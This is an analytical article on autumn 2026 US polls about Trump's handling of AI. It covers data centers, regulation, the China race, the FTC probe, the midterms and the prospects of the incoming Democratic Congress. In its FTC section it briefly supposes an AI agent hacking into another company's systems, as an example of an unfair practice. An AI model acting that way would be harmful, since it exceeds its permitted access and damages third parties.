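Sixty-six percent of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, and 30% supported it. Opposition rose to 72% when Ipsos asked about building them in people's own communities. It was higher in rural areas (78%) than in suburbs (72%) or cities (69%), probably in part because data centers are more likely to be built near rural residents. Eighty percent of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 69% of those aged 65 or over.

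Data centers were a harder problem for Trump than regulation because he had promoted them insistently. Fifty-eight percent of Republicans opposed having one in their own community, despite his promise that technology companies would pay for schools and reduce energy costs. Some of those Republicans may have objected only to the location. ABC did not report overall Republican support for new data centers nationally, but the highest support it found was 53%, among MAGA Republicans.

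Eighty percent of MAGA Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 53% supported new data centers, the part of his AI policy he had defended most often in public. So at least 27% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling without supporting new data centers, another sign that people could approve without agreeing with his policies.

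## How the result compares with other polls on Trump and AI

Between September and November 2026, disapproval of Trump's handling of AI ranged from 52% to 67% across five national polls. It was highest, at 67%, in the October poll and one by AP-NORC. Most of the spread probably comes from how easily respondents could avoid taking a side. Among those who took a side, disapproval was between 68% and 73% in every poll.

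### Ratings of Trump's handling of AI

The lowest figure comes from *Trump and AI*, the online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Fifty-two percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 19% approved and 29% were not sure. Interviewing began the day after Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax.

It is unclear who paid for this survey because its one-page results sheet does not name a sponsor. The sheet's layout closely resembles toplines from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2026), which both campaign for stricter AI rules. Because both groups use this layout, it does not identify either as the sponsor. A sponsor had little chance to influence the rating, because the wording was neutral and the rating came before the survey's questions about safety and innovation.

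A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people, published on 14 September, asked how well Trump had handled AI. Fifty-seven percent said poorly, up from 50% in March, and 23% said well, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Opinion had therefore worsened before the "hoax" remark.

AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, finishing the day before Trump and the companies signed the September accord. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, as Ortutay and Sanders reported, and 31% approved. Ipsos began the October poll ten days after the signing and also found 67% disapproval, so the accord does not seem to have improved Trump's rating. Given the sampling error in both polls, the rating could still have changed by up to about 4 points in either direction.

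The most recent rating of Trump's handling of AI is from a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, in which 56% disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Approve | Disapprove | Neither answer | Disapproval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll, published 14 September | 1,000 people | 23% (well) | 57% (poorly) | 20% | 71% |
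| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | 19% | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 31% | 67% | 2% | 68% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | 30% | 67% | 3% | 69% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | Registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% | 68% |

AP-NORC and the October poll drew adults from randomly recruited panels, the mid-September survey used web panels of likely voters, and the November figures cover registered voters. These differences in sampling probably matter less than the answer choices the polls offered. The Massachusetts poll covered Americans in general, as the October poll did, yet its 57% is much closer to the results from the two polls of voters. Like those two polls, it had a large group of people who gave neither answer.

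The survey of likely voters offered "not sure" as an answer and had the largest unsure group, at 29%, even though likely voters tend to follow politics more closely than other adults and so should be less likely to have no opinion. When AP-NORC asked about Trump's job performance, it pressed people who had no opinion to say which way they leaned. If it did the same when it asked about AI, that would explain why only 2% gave no rating.

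### Removing the "not sure" answers

A simple way to compare the polls is to leave out everyone who took no side and divide disapproval by the total of approval and disapproval:

- Mid-September survey: 52 / (52 + 19) = 52 / 71 = 73%
- October poll: 67 / (67 + 30) = 67 / 97 = 69%
- November poll: 56 / (56 + 26) = 56 / 82 = 68%

Excluding respondents who were not sure shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest disapproval from 15 points to 5. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also reflect party differences in who was unsure. In the mid-September survey, 42% of Republicans and 36% of independents were not sure, compared with 10% of Democrats, so excluding the unsure leaves a group with too many Democrats.

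Working out the figure separately for each party corrects this. Among people with an opinion, 96% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 31% of Republicans disapproved. The survey's national results imply that each group made up about a third of the sample, which gives:

(96% + 77% + 31%) / 3 = 68%

That almost exactly matches the results of the other polls. The party figures are also within a few points of those in the October poll, where nearly everyone chose a side. When people who are unsure about Trump and AI have to choose, they apparently split much like the rest of their party. The November figure may be slightly too high for the same reason, though fewer people in that poll lacked an opinion.

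These results support the finding of a stable majority against Trump's handling of AI. Disapproval was above 50% in all five polls, even with people who took no side included in the total, although the mid-September survey's 52% exceeds half by less than its 4-point margin of error.

The October figures make opinion look more settled than it was. Only 3% of respondents gave no rating in October, compared with 18% in November and 29% in mid-September. If the October poll had offered a no-opinion option like those in the other two polls, perhaps 15% to 26% of its respondents would have chosen it. In mid-September, likely voters who were unsure outnumbered those who approved, and people without a firm view are presumably the easiest to win over.

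Questions about data centers follow the same pattern. In the Massachusetts poll, 65% opposed a local data center and about a quarter neither supported nor opposed one. In a CNBC poll, 63% opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and 13% favored one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). In the October poll, where few people were neutral on data centers, 72% opposed one in their own community.

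### Whether Trump takes the risks seriously

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, published on 7 October, used a more specific question than the one about handling. Fifty-seven percent said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or had not taken them seriously at all, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Nearly as many, 54 percent, said the same of Congress.

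*美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported that interviewing took six days and ended on Monday, 5 October. Interviewing therefore began the day after the accord was signed, when the promise of outside audits was recent news. A third of Republicans were among the 57%.

In the same poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, so at least 28% of Republicans must have wanted stricter regulation but did not fault the administration's attitude to the risks. This is close to the October poll, in which at least 22% of Republicans wanted more regulation but did not disapprove of Trump on AI.

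Eighty-four percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Sixty-two percent feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Fifty-seven percent opposed the government's use of AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025.

Voters also thought Trump's priorities differed from their own. In the mid-September survey, 76% put safety first and 12% put innovation first, but 55% said Trump prioritized innovation most and 13% said he prioritized safety most. Even among Republicans, 73% put safety first, while 42% thought Trump put innovation first. In November, CNN data analyst Harry Enten similarly concluded that voters did not think the administration had the right priorities on AI, EconoTimes reported.

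A CNN poll, conducted by SSRS and released on 24 September, included a question similar to the October poll's question on regulation. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), 63% of Republicans, 67% of independents and 85% of Democrats thought the federal government had not done enough to regulate AI's development.

The Republican share in the October poll, 54%, was lower than in the CNN poll or the Reuters/Ipsos poll (61%). The accord probably doesn't explain the difference, because Reuters and Ipsos interviewed people after it was signed. Question wording varied, but if the October poll was wrong about Republicans, it more likely understated their support for regulation than overstated it.

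Nearly two-thirds of registered voters told CNN that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. As in the Fox News poll in May, respondents did not have to rank AI against other issues.

### Regulation, slower development and a pause

People who want stricter rules do not necessarily want companies to stop developing AI. In several autumn polls that covered the pace of development as well as regulation, support was much lower for more severe restrictions.

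Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error for Republicans was 4.7 points, so the share of them who thought AI was developing too fast may have been slightly under half. The question asked only about speed, and someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to slow it down.

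Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September on what should be done about AI. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Given four options for what companies should do about the pace of AI development, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

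So at least 56% of adults supported compulsory safety standards without wanting companies to stop. A CBS News poll in September similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

The safety standards question is a good test of support for binding rules because it mentioned a drawback, though it left out others, such as higher prices, and used the appealing phrase "independent safety standards." Quinnipiac found that 91 percent of adults thought it was important for the country to establish "guardrails," but this is weaker evidence because the word is vague enough to include voluntary measures. Trump had also used the word in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

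CNBC's poll, published on 24 October, gave voters a more direct choice. Nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favored a pause, Political Wire reported. This result, from Trump's most loyal supporters, is one of the clearest in favor of continued development.

It does not amount to support for a hands-off policy, though. The option that most MAGA supporters chose included Congress writing regulations in the meantime, so people could choose it whether or not they wanted new rules. The 27% is also high for a group whose leader had dismissed calls for a slowdown. Some MAGA supporters might have chosen slower development if the poll had offered that option, as Quinnipiac's did.

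Limiting data centers is also a separate demand from regulating AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters supported restricting data center construction, including 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans. At least 18% of Republicans therefore wanted stricter AI regulation but did not support limits on data centers.

Some people who answered "too little" to the regulation question in October may have wanted AI development to stop, but Quinnipiac's results suggest they were a minority.

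### The trade-off with China

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is that China would catch up, and many Americans accept part of it. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, reports that 69% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but 81% said safety should come before innovation.

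Since 86% supported independent safety standards and 69% wanted to stay ahead of China, at least 55% of adults held both views. They may have thought the country could do both, or may not have considered whether the two goals conflict. Bloomberg noted that it is unclear how people ranked competition with China against safety.

AP-NORC's results suggest that safety mattered more to people than innovation or competition. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with countries such as China. Republicans rated that competition as more important than Democrats did. But people rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

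Earlier polls had made respondents choose between stricter AI rules and protecting the American lead over China. In April, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Balara had reported a similar preference for caution in December 2025. But survey respondents face no consequences for accepting a possible loss of the lead, and voters might answer differently if a Chinese company released a model far better than any American one.

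Few Americans share Trump's belief that the country is ahead of China in AI. In June, 12% of adults thought the United States was more advanced, 36% thought China was, and a third were not sure, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Among Republicans and people who leaned Republican, 17% put the United States ahead and 30% put China ahead. These views make the case for protecting an American lead less persuasive to the public, though people who think the country is behind could see a stronger reason to hurry.

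### Results more favorable to Trump and his party

Approval of Trump's handling of AI was 31% or lower in all five polls, but other autumn results were better for him or his party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. The article called AI the poll's only silver lining for Republicans.

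Opinion of AI itself also improved in early October. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in a survey from 1 to 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans were more favorable than Americans overall. A majority in the October survey still disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so some people who liked the technology must have disliked his policy or Trump himself.

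That is a milder view of AI than in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a week later, in which 57% called AI bad for society. The two results do not contradict each other, since people may well enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about what the technology will do to the country. As a progressive project, Navigator had no obvious reason to make AI look popular during a dispute over Trump's support for it.

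Navigator found a small Democratic advantage on trust to handle AI, the opposite of the New York Times/Siena result. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Democrats' October lead, 26% to 19%, was larger, but much smaller than the 37-point gap between disapproval and approval of Trump. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party said that neither was.

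## The White House response and what followed the poll

ABC News and The Washington Post reported the AI results on 21 October. The next day, International Business Times contrasted them with the administration's long-standing position that AI and data centers are essential to American prosperity and national security, and that excessive regulation would be harmful. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), a summary on a Texas radio station's website, included no comment from the White House.

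The administration had been making this argument for more than a year, so it is a defense of existing policy rather than a reply to the poll. The argument also concerns regulation more than Trump's overall performance. Someone who accepts it has a reason to answer "about the right amount" to the regulation question, but may still disapprove of Trump's handling of AI because of a nearby data center.

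### Growth and jobs

Trump had urged unfettered AI development partly to fuel the American economy, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against overpriced markets and a prominent AI skeptic, gave this argument some support. He wrote that the AI boom was the only thing holding up the economy and that Trump could not risk letting it slow, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026). "The only thing" is surely an exaggeration, but Burry had no wish to flatter the industry, and he agreed with the administration that a sudden stop would hurt the economy.

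However, this is a much better argument against halting AI than against regulating it. A law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models would apply to a handful of companies and would not stop anyone from building a data center. If a test delayed a model by a month, the developer would lose a month's revenue from it. The cost would be greater if investors feared that reviews could go on indefinitely, which is a good reason to give reviewers a deadline.

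Economic dependence on AI is also a reason for caution. The more businesses rely on a few models, the more damage they suffer if an accident forces a developer to withdraw one.

The administration had persuaded few people on jobs. In the October poll, 13% saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many. The public could be wrong, since people can more easily picture the jobs a technology will replace than the ones it will create. Still, national growth does not guarantee that a worker who loses a job will find another as good. Data centers do little to address that worry, because they employ many people during construction but far fewer afterward.

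### The race with China

In a television interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump argued against any regulations that would put America in "a deep second position" and claimed that China had nothing comparable (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering some services to the public. The rules mostly cover political content, so they may slow developers less than tests for hacking or biological weapons would. Still, Chinese companies have built strong models under them, which suggests that some compulsory review need not prevent fast progress.

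The argument is strongest where an AI model offers a military advantage. An American law cannot slow a Chinese laboratory, so even a short delay could matter if the two countries were nearly level. But on 29 September Trump said "we're leading by a lot", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. With a large lead, a few weeks of testing would not put the country in second place. Some rules could protect the lead, for example by requiring developers to guard their models against theft.

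The administration also regulates American technology when it thinks China would otherwise benefit. In mid-November, the Commerce Department announced new licensing requirements for advanced AI chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data center operators there would need American permission before supplying local customers with the chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The aim was to keep China from using American-designed chips in other countries, and the administration evidently thought this was worth the sales that American chipmakers could lose. It therefore objects to rules that it expects to slow the United States more than China, and whether a safety test would do so depends on how long the test takes.

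### The harm from excessive regulation

Regulators with broad powers and little time can easily do more damage than they intend, and the administration itself provided the best recent example. The Commerce Department's June restriction on foreign access left even Anthropic's American customers without two models for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

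Supporters of regulation can cite the same example. The department had not published a standard for when a model was too dangerous to sell, so Anthropic could not have tested against one beforehand. A law that set out the tests, gave officials a deadline and let companies appeal would make a sudden shutdown less likely.

Compliance costs are a more general concern, because a start-up with ten employees cannot hire a team of lawyers like the one Google already has. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. The draft House bill from June would do this by applying its federal requirements only to the largest developers. An exemption would not help a start-up whose product depends on a large developer's delayed model.

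Hardly anyone favors "excessive" regulation, so the word doesn't specify how much is appropriate. In its May survey, ARI (2026) asked Republican voters to choose between statements by two Trump officials. Twelve percent preferred David Sacks' "We've got to let the private sector cook", and 71% preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Either choice let them side with the administration, which makes the question less partisan than most. But Bessent's statement is much easier to like, because it promises safety without mentioning any downside.

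### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

Trump justified the September accord by saying that companies understood they had to police themselves. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters that day.

The voluntary approach has some merit. Most leading developers promised outside audits within weeks of the September alarm, while Congress remained deadlocked. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

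Outsiders could not tell how well the arrangements worked. The White House finalized its framework for testing advanced models in August, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out. Without the framework, outsiders could not check whether the tests a model passed were demanding. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, but the government could publish its general standards without the test questions.

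The independence of the government's testers was also in doubt by November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report based on unnamed sources, described a request that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence report informally to a White House office. The center appears to be CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, under a new name. Closer contact could give the testers more influence over policy, but it could also let political staff press them to approve a favored company's model or delay a rival's. An informal arrangement would leave little record of who made the decision.

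Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

The same advice shows a weakness in relying on promises, since a company takes on more legal risk the more it promises. A compulsory standard removes the advantage of promising nothing because every company has to meet it. When ARI asked Republican voters about this choice, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

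### Whether a president should follow the polls

Trump could concede that most Americans want more regulation and still decline to provide it. Few voters know how to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and people who answer a poll are not responsible for the results of a bad law. The politician Edmund Burke argued in 1774 that elected officials should use their own judgment, telling voters in Bristol, England, that a representative who gave it up for their opinion would betray them.

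This is a good argument about how to design the rules, but a weaker one about whether to have them. Engineers can estimate how often a test will miss a dangerous model, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept for faster progress, because that is a judgment about values. The experts also did not agree with Trump, and some of the most urgent warnings in September came from people who build the models.

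The argument also holds only if knowing more would change people's minds. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 79% still favored compulsory testing after reading five arguments against it, although reading them would not have made respondents experts.

The October poll is a much weaker guide to which law Trump should support, because "too little" could refer to many kinds of rules. A president who took the result seriously could reasonably start by asking Congress for options without committing to a bill.

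Trump seemed to want to win the public over on AI, and he did not generally argue that its opinion was irrelevant. He predicted that data centers would become "very popular", and he liked the idea of a public stake in AI companies because he thought Americans would like the technology better if they shared in the profits.

### Trump's remarks in November

Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. Over the next 16 days, Trump made three widely quoted remarks about AI, which are easy to misread as repeated reversals on regulation.

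On 6 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", that he would work with states that wanted to become "RICH by having them", and that "only foolish leadership" would say no. "Them" makes sense only if he meant data centers, and Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026) also interpreted the post as a defense of building them. The remark was therefore about where companies build data centers, not about rules for how they develop AI.

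It was a notable choice of subject three days after a heavy defeat. Raw Story cited an August Heatmap Pro poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a new data center near their home, after a 33-point swing against the facilities in a year. Some Republicans in conservative states had called for moratoriums.

Two days later, Ross Douthat interviewed Trump on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Asked whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, Trump said the risks were manageable, added "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. This was a real change in rhetoric from 29 September, when he promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails. But Reuters noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. Developers already had guardrails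 of a sort in the September accord, and Trump may have meant only those.

On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and promised not to allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

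The two statements on regulation are compatible if Trump would accept light safeguards but not strict ones. The audiences also differed. On American television he was discussing work with the party that had just won Congress, while in Shenzhen he was addressing foreign governments and may have been rejecting international rules, as he had in September. Even so, his rejection of "any form of robust regulation" is hard to reconcile with the compulsory testing that most Americans favored in earlier polls.

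Trump's tone softened and then partly hardened again, while his policy on AI developers stayed the same. None of the three remarks came with a proposal to make the June order's reviews compulsory or with support for a particular bill. The administration did issue a binding rule in November, but it concerned chips. There was also no sign that the public had noticed a change, since 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the November Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by EconoTimes.

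An hour after the interview, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as chief of staff, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force reported to Trump and Wiles, so it would presumably have a new supervisor barely a month after Trump announced it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun over the summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

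Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC did not need a new AI law for this, because Congress long ago gave it power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them, for example by advertising a safeguard that does not work. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An AI agent that hacks into another company's systems might count as unfair, although the FTC would have to persuade a court that a law about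 business practices covers the case.

These powers are slower and narrower than a safety law. The FTC can investigate whether a company kept its promises or harmed people, but it cannot make every developer pass a test before releasing a model. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In privacy cases, these orders have required companies to hire outside assessors for as long as 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer would legally require that company to undergo the kind of audit that was only promised in the September accord.

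The FTC's investigation makes "hands-off" a less accurate description of the federal government as a whole. The agency is formally independent, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so it would be odd to treat its work as unrelated to the administration. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended in 2025 that Biden-era FTC investigations be reviewed in case they held AI back, but a year later the agency was running a large investigation of its own.

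Still, enforcing an existing law is consistent with a policy of avoiding new ones. Trump had said in September that law enforcement would deal with misuse. The investigation began months before the poll, so it was not a response to it. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas at about the time interviewing ended, so few respondents could have known about them when they answered.

### AI in the midterm elections

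Republicans lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, CBS News reported. They also lost statewide offices in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina that Democrats had not won in decades.

WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties had campaigned on. The candidates talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

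Those accounts are compatible, because candidates can talk a lot about an issue that changes few votes. Polling before the election mostly supports Transformer's account. In May, 2% of voters in Puck's poll named AI as their top issue. Between April and October, Democrats gained less ground against Republicans on AI than on most other issues in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos polls. Most voters in CNN's poll called AI and data centers important to their vote, but this is weaker evidence because they were not asked to rank issues. Trump blamed the losses partly on "bad messaging" on the economy, and he said his immigration crackdown had at times been "too tough".

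Data centers are the most likely exception. A resident who objects to a planned site can vote against the officials who approved it, and a local ballot measure lets residents vote on the issue alone. A race for Congress rarely offers such a clear choice, especially if both candidates promise to protect people from AI.

Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favoring AI safety did well. Those results would have encouraged legislators to support regulation, whatever their cause. But a group's win rate is poor evidence of its influence in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. If the safety groups backed more Democrats in close races, many of their candidates would have won without them.

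### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats will take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. On 5 November, with some votes still uncounted, they were on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 House seats, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026).

That is enough to control the agenda but not to make law alone. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a minority can block them. If Trump vetoes a bill that passes both houses, Congress can enact it only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if every member voted and all the Democrats agreed.

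| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | More than 250 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | At least 54 | Up to 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | More than 250 | Up to 39 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | At least 54 | Up to 13 |

An AI bill could plausibly win the support of six Republican senators. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a moratorium on state AI laws, although voting to leave the states alone is easier than agreeing on a federal rule. It would be much harder to find 13 Republican senators and 39 House Republicans willing to defy Trump.

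In the October poll, 54% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so a Republican legislator could vote for a popular safety bill without much fear. But about 68% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI. Once Trump had vetoed the bill, the vote to override would also be a vote on him, and many of the voters who wanted the bill might side with the president.

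Congress can override a Trump veto. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Both houses overrode him by wide margins. It helped that the bill paid for things members of both parties considered essential, which is also one reason legislators like to attach other measures to the defense bill. Supporters of preemption tried to do so in 2025, and supporters of AI safety rules could try it in 2027.

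A compromise with Trump looks more likely than an override. He wants one national standard that limits state AI laws, while many Democrats want binding duties for developers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combined the two. Any such bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats could then ask for stricter terms, but they could also wait, because state laws remain in force without a federal deal, except where a court blocks them, and a president elected in 2028 might be easier to negotiate with.

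Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but said it would still need Trump's signature. A bill can also become law unsigned if the president takes no action for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. That could suit a president who disliked a popular bill but did not want to be seen vetoing it.

Congress may pass a law on chip exports before it passes one on AI safety. An alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia had encouraged members who favor a harder line on China to push again for stricter export controls, Business Standard reported. Such a law would be binding federal AI policy, but it would do little for poll respondents who said the government was regulating AI too little and were worried about hacking or lost jobs.

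### Investigations without Trump's signature

Congress can investigate without the president's approval, through committee hearings and subpoenas. Robert Garcia, who is in line to lead the House's main oversight committee, issued a two-word statement on election night, "Lawyer up." WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate, including AI companies, data centers, and ties between the White House and the industry. On 23 November, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

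Companies may face several inquiries into the same matter because House and Senate committees have overlapping responsibilities, according to WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026). Multiple inquiries could give the public more facts, but they could also lead committees to compete for headlines and question the same executives repeatedly.

The unpublished testing framework and any audits that companies have commissioned under the September accord are obvious documents to seek. Audits that found serious problems would make voluntary oversight harder to defend, but thorough audits that companies acted on would make Trump's approach look better than it did in October.

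But a subpoena does not guarantee an answer. Morrison Foerster warned that enforcing one is difficult and that committees usually prefer to negotiate. The administration can also resist requests for its own records, and litigation could last for much of the two-year Congress.

State officials are another source of pressure. WilmerHale advised AI companies to assess their legal exposure in states that had elected new attorneys general, who can enforce state consumer protection laws without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department's task force could challenge a state's AI law in court but would have a harder time challenging a fraud law that applies to every business.
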